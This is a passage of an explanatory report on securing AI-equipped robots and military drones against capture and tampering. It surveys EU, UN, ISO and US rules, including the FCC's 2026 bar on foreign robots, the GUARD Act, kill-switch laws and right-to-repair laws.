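Technicians can still open the arm and fit new seals afterwards, so repairs stay cheap. If the server fails, every arm that depends on it could stop, so the factory needs a spare. Records of who opened which robot also let the factory monitor its staff, and it should use them only for security.

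### A military drone

An army should assume that the enemy will capture some of its drones. If the enemy recovers 100 a month, even an attack that works one time in a hundred will probably succeed within three months. Jamming makes stop commands unreliable, and low mechanical limits would defeat the drone's purpose.

For an army drone, the best mix is probably tamper-resistant hardware that holds few secrets. The drone can carry a small model for its mission instead of the army's best one. Its crew can load the decryption key before take-off into memory that loses its contents when the power fails, so a captor who finds the drone with a flat battery gets only encrypted files. The army should also replace the model often, so a captured copy soon goes out of date.

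Tying the motor controllers to the original control unit would make a captured drone harder to reuse, but it would also stop the army's own soldiers from building one working drone out of two wrecks. A brief power failure in flight would erase the key, so the basic flight software has to work without it. Location records are private and could also lead the enemy to the pilot, so the drone shouldn't store its launch position.

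### European and international rules

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets security requirements for products that connect to a device or network. United Nations Regulation No. 155 (R155) covers the cybersecurity of road vehicles. ISO revised its international safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, in 2025.

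| Rule | Main scope | Date | Does it cover a captor with the machine in hand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Most machines, including factory robots | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Partly, if the tampering could make the machine dangerous |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Most products with software and a connection | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Partly, but it leaves room for changes the user authorises |
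| R155 | Cars, goods vehicles, some trailers and some quads | All new vehicles in the EU since 7 July 2024, new types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026 | Yes |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots | 2025 | Only where a security threat affects safety |

Annex III of the EU Machinery Regulation requires makers to protect safety-critical software and data against "accidental or intentional corruption". The machine must record any intervention in its software, legitimate or not, and be able to show at any time which safety software it has. This amounts to a legal requirement for tamper evidence. It would help the later owner of a robot like Unitree's Go2, who had no way to check whether its software was genuine.

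Control systems must also withstand, where the risks call for it, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. This wording describes a thief better than an owner. Another clause forbids changes to settings by operators if the changes could create a hazard, which may cover an owner who raises a speed cap. Neither clause protects the weights from someone who copies them without making the machine dangerous.

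The regulation also requires automated machines to have a connection for diagnostic equipment, which may give captors a way in, as the Go2's unprotected port does. A maker can probably satisfy both requirements by fitting the port and locking it.

The regulation excludes weapons, so it wouldn't cover an armed drone. It also excludes some household appliances covered by other EU rules, and it is unclear how regulators will classify a home humanoid.

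Where the risks justify it, the Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to keep stored data confidential, for example by encrypting it, and to limit the ways into the product, including external interfaces. Stored data could include a model's weights. Makers must also protect programs against changes "not authorised by the user". This covers changes made by a thief, but it doesn't require makers to lock out a lawful owner, who is usually the user.

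Since September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, even in products sold before then. These reports could supply some of the missing evidence about tampering, although they go to the authorities and not directly to the public. The Act covers only exploitation without the system owner's permission, so an owner who copied the weights from their own robot wouldn't trigger a report.

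The Act lists tamper-resistant processors as "important" products and smartcards as "critical" ones, and products on either list can face stricter checks. Robots as a category are on neither list, so a maker could buy a chip that had passed a demanding assessment and put it in a robot that only the maker had assessed. The Act doesn't apply to products made exclusively for defence, or to cars and other vehicles under the EU's type-approval rules.

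R155 covers those vehicles. A carmaker needs a certified cybersecurity management system and must show that each vehicle type is protected before selling it, according to VicOne's *UN R155 compliance*. The regulation's annex of threats includes extracting proprietary software and cryptographic keys from a vehicle, and adding or replacing electronic hardware. Researchers did much of this to Tesla's Autopilot computer, so R155 addresses physical capture most clearly of the four rules. It also covers quads with automated driving at Level 3 or above, according to the British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, but a pavement delivery robot usually fits none of its vehicle categories.

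The 2025 revision of ISO 10218 added cybersecurity requirements, but only as far as they affect the safety of industrial robots. It therefore covers tampering that makes a robot arm move too fast, but not copying the arm's model weights. The standard doesn't cover consumer or military robots, and it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

### The American bar on new foreign robots

On 28 July 2026 the US communications regulator, the FCC (2026), added new models of foreign-made mobile robots to its Covered List of equipment that threatens national security. The listing bars them from receiving the authorisation that most electronic devices need for import or sale in the United States. The day before, the FCC had received a finding from a group of agencies convened by the White House, and the law requires it to act on such findings.

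The rule covers ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds, sense their surroundings, have a network connection and work at a distance from a human operator. According to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters*, the definition counts a model's weights as part of the software that makes a machine an advanced robot. It excludes fixed industrial robots, connected vehicles, certain medical devices and drones, though the FCC had already listed foreign-made drones separately in December 2025. The definition includes robot vacuums and lawn mowers, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026).

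The agencies' two main reasons were that dependence on foreign suppliers could disrupt the economy and national security, and that weak cybersecurity could endanger critical infrastructure. They warned that hostile actors could use the robots' data to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer the robots". K&L Gates reports that the finding cites an incident in which someone gained remote access to as many as 7,000 foreign-made robots in American homes. This seems to be Azdoufal's accidental access to DJI vacuums, which were spread across 24 countries. If so, they can't all have been in American homes.

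The bar doesn't affect robots people already have, models the FCC had already authorised, or purchases by the federal government. The Department of War can also exempt a robot or a class of robots, but applicants must submit details of their investors and suppliers and a plan to move production to the United States.

"Foreign" refers to where a company makes the robot, not where the company is based. A robot counts as domestic if its maker builds it in the United States and domestic parts make up more than 65 per cent of its component costs, rising to 75 per cent in 2029. An American company that builds its robots in Canada therefore needs an exemption, while a foreign company with a factory in Ohio may not need one.

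None of this addresses physical capture. An American-made robot that stores its model on an unencrypted drive can pass the test, while a Japanese robot with the best tamper-sensing case available fails unless the Department of War intervenes. The rule guards against the maker or the maker's government, which is reasonable because a maker can reach every robot it has sold and a thief usually reaches only one. Captors can also still buy the older models.

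The rule could make some robots easier to tamper with. FCC rules normally forbid changes to listed equipment, including software updates. The FCC has waived this ban for robots it had already authorised, so that they can receive security fixes until at least 1 January 2029. If it doesn't extend the waiver, known flaws could go unfixed in robots that Americans still use. Hardware changes need a separate waiver, and the FCC granted the first one for a robot in October 2026, according to *Covered List Roundup*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

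### The GUARD Act

On 3 June 2026, before the FCC acted, Representative John Moolenaar and two colleagues introduced a narrower bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Guarding the U.S. against Adversarial Robotics Dominance Act of 2026*, or GUARD Act. It would give a national security agency one year to decide whether robots from makers tied to "countries of concern" pose an unacceptable risk. If the agency missed the deadline, the FCC would have to list all of these robots. The bill covers robots that walk on two or four legs and the software that controls them.

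The FCC's decision is broader in most respects, because it covers every foreign country and includes wheeled robots. But the bill applies based on who makes a robot rather than where it is made, so it could cover a Chinese company's robot built in the United States, or one from a company that licenses technology from a Chinese maker.

Moolenaar has said he worries that home robots could send sensitive data to the Chinese Communist Party, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Legislative Hearing Spotlights Moolenaar's Bill Banning Dangerous Robots*. Like the FCC's rule, his bill addresses danger from the maker. It would not require robots to resist tampering by someone who opens them.

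Part of the bill is now in the House version of the annual defence bill, which passed on 22 July. That version would require the Pentagon to begin deciding whether to ban Chinese robots nationwide, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Effort to Ban Chinese Robots Moves Forward in House Passed NDAA*. It would also bar the Pentagon from buying, leasing or operating humanoids linked to foreign adversaries, according to Richard Chen of the South China Morning Post. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) was still comparing the House text with a Senate committee's version, so the final wording was not yet settled.

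A separate proposal, the American Security Robotics Act, would ban the whole federal government from buying or operating ground robots made by "foreign entities of concern", according to Senator Cotton's office. The FCC's rule doesn't restrict federal purchases.

These bills could still reduce one risk from capture. If an army doesn't use robots whose maker may be helping the enemy, an enemy who captures one of its robots can't ask the maker for the keys.

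### Laws on kill switches

The Machinery Regulation requires most machines to have an emergency stop, but this is a local control, such as a red button, that a captor can reach as easily as anyone else. The regulation also limits how a remote switch or a lease can work, because losing the network must not create a hazard and a machine must not drop what it is holding.

California has gone further with robotaxis. Since July 2026, emergency officials have been able to send a company an electronic boundary around an area, and the company has two minutes to direct its vehicles to leave or avoid it. This gives the authorities some remote control over a fleet, but it wouldn't stop a captor who had disconnected a car from the network.

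Phones offer a better model for a law against theft. California has required new smartphones to have a kill switch since July 2015. Owners can turn the feature off, and the rightful user must be able to restore a disabled phone. A similar law for home robots could require an activation lock without giving the maker its own kill switch.

Governments may be reluctant to require off switches that foreign makers control. When the FCC listed robots in July, it also listed foreign-made power inverters, which connect solar panels and batteries to the electricity grid. One stated reason was that foreign firms could turn the inverters off. A law requiring makers to build off switches into their robots would create the same danger unless it also specified who could use them.

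### The right to repair

Repair laws limit how far makers can lock their products. A 2024 EU directive, which member states had to apply from 31 July 2026, restricts hardware and software techniques that obstruct repair, unless the maker has a legitimate reason. Its product list includes phones and washing machines but not humanoids. The Cyber Resilience Act exempts identical spare parts, and R155 does not affect other rules on replacement parts.

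Oregon's 2024 repair law bans "parts pairing" in many consumer electronics. In parts pairing, a device rejects a working replacement part because the maker hasn't approved it. If a similar law covered home humanoids, it could forbid motor controllers that reject a substitute control unit.

American copyright law generally forbids bypassing the digital locks on software, but current exemptions let owners do so to repair many consumer devices and researchers do so to test security in good faith. An owner who opens a humanoid to fix its arm may therefore be acting lawfully, even if the maker's terms forbid it.

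A maker can reconcile some of these demands by having the robot accept a replacement part, such as a controller, from any source once the registered owner approves it. A thief without the owner's account couldn't approve a part, and an independent repairer wouldn't need the maker's permission. Limits that protect other people would need a further check, because an owner could otherwise approve a controller that didn't enforce them. A repairer might have to show that the new controller enforces the same speed and force limits before the robot can move at full strength.
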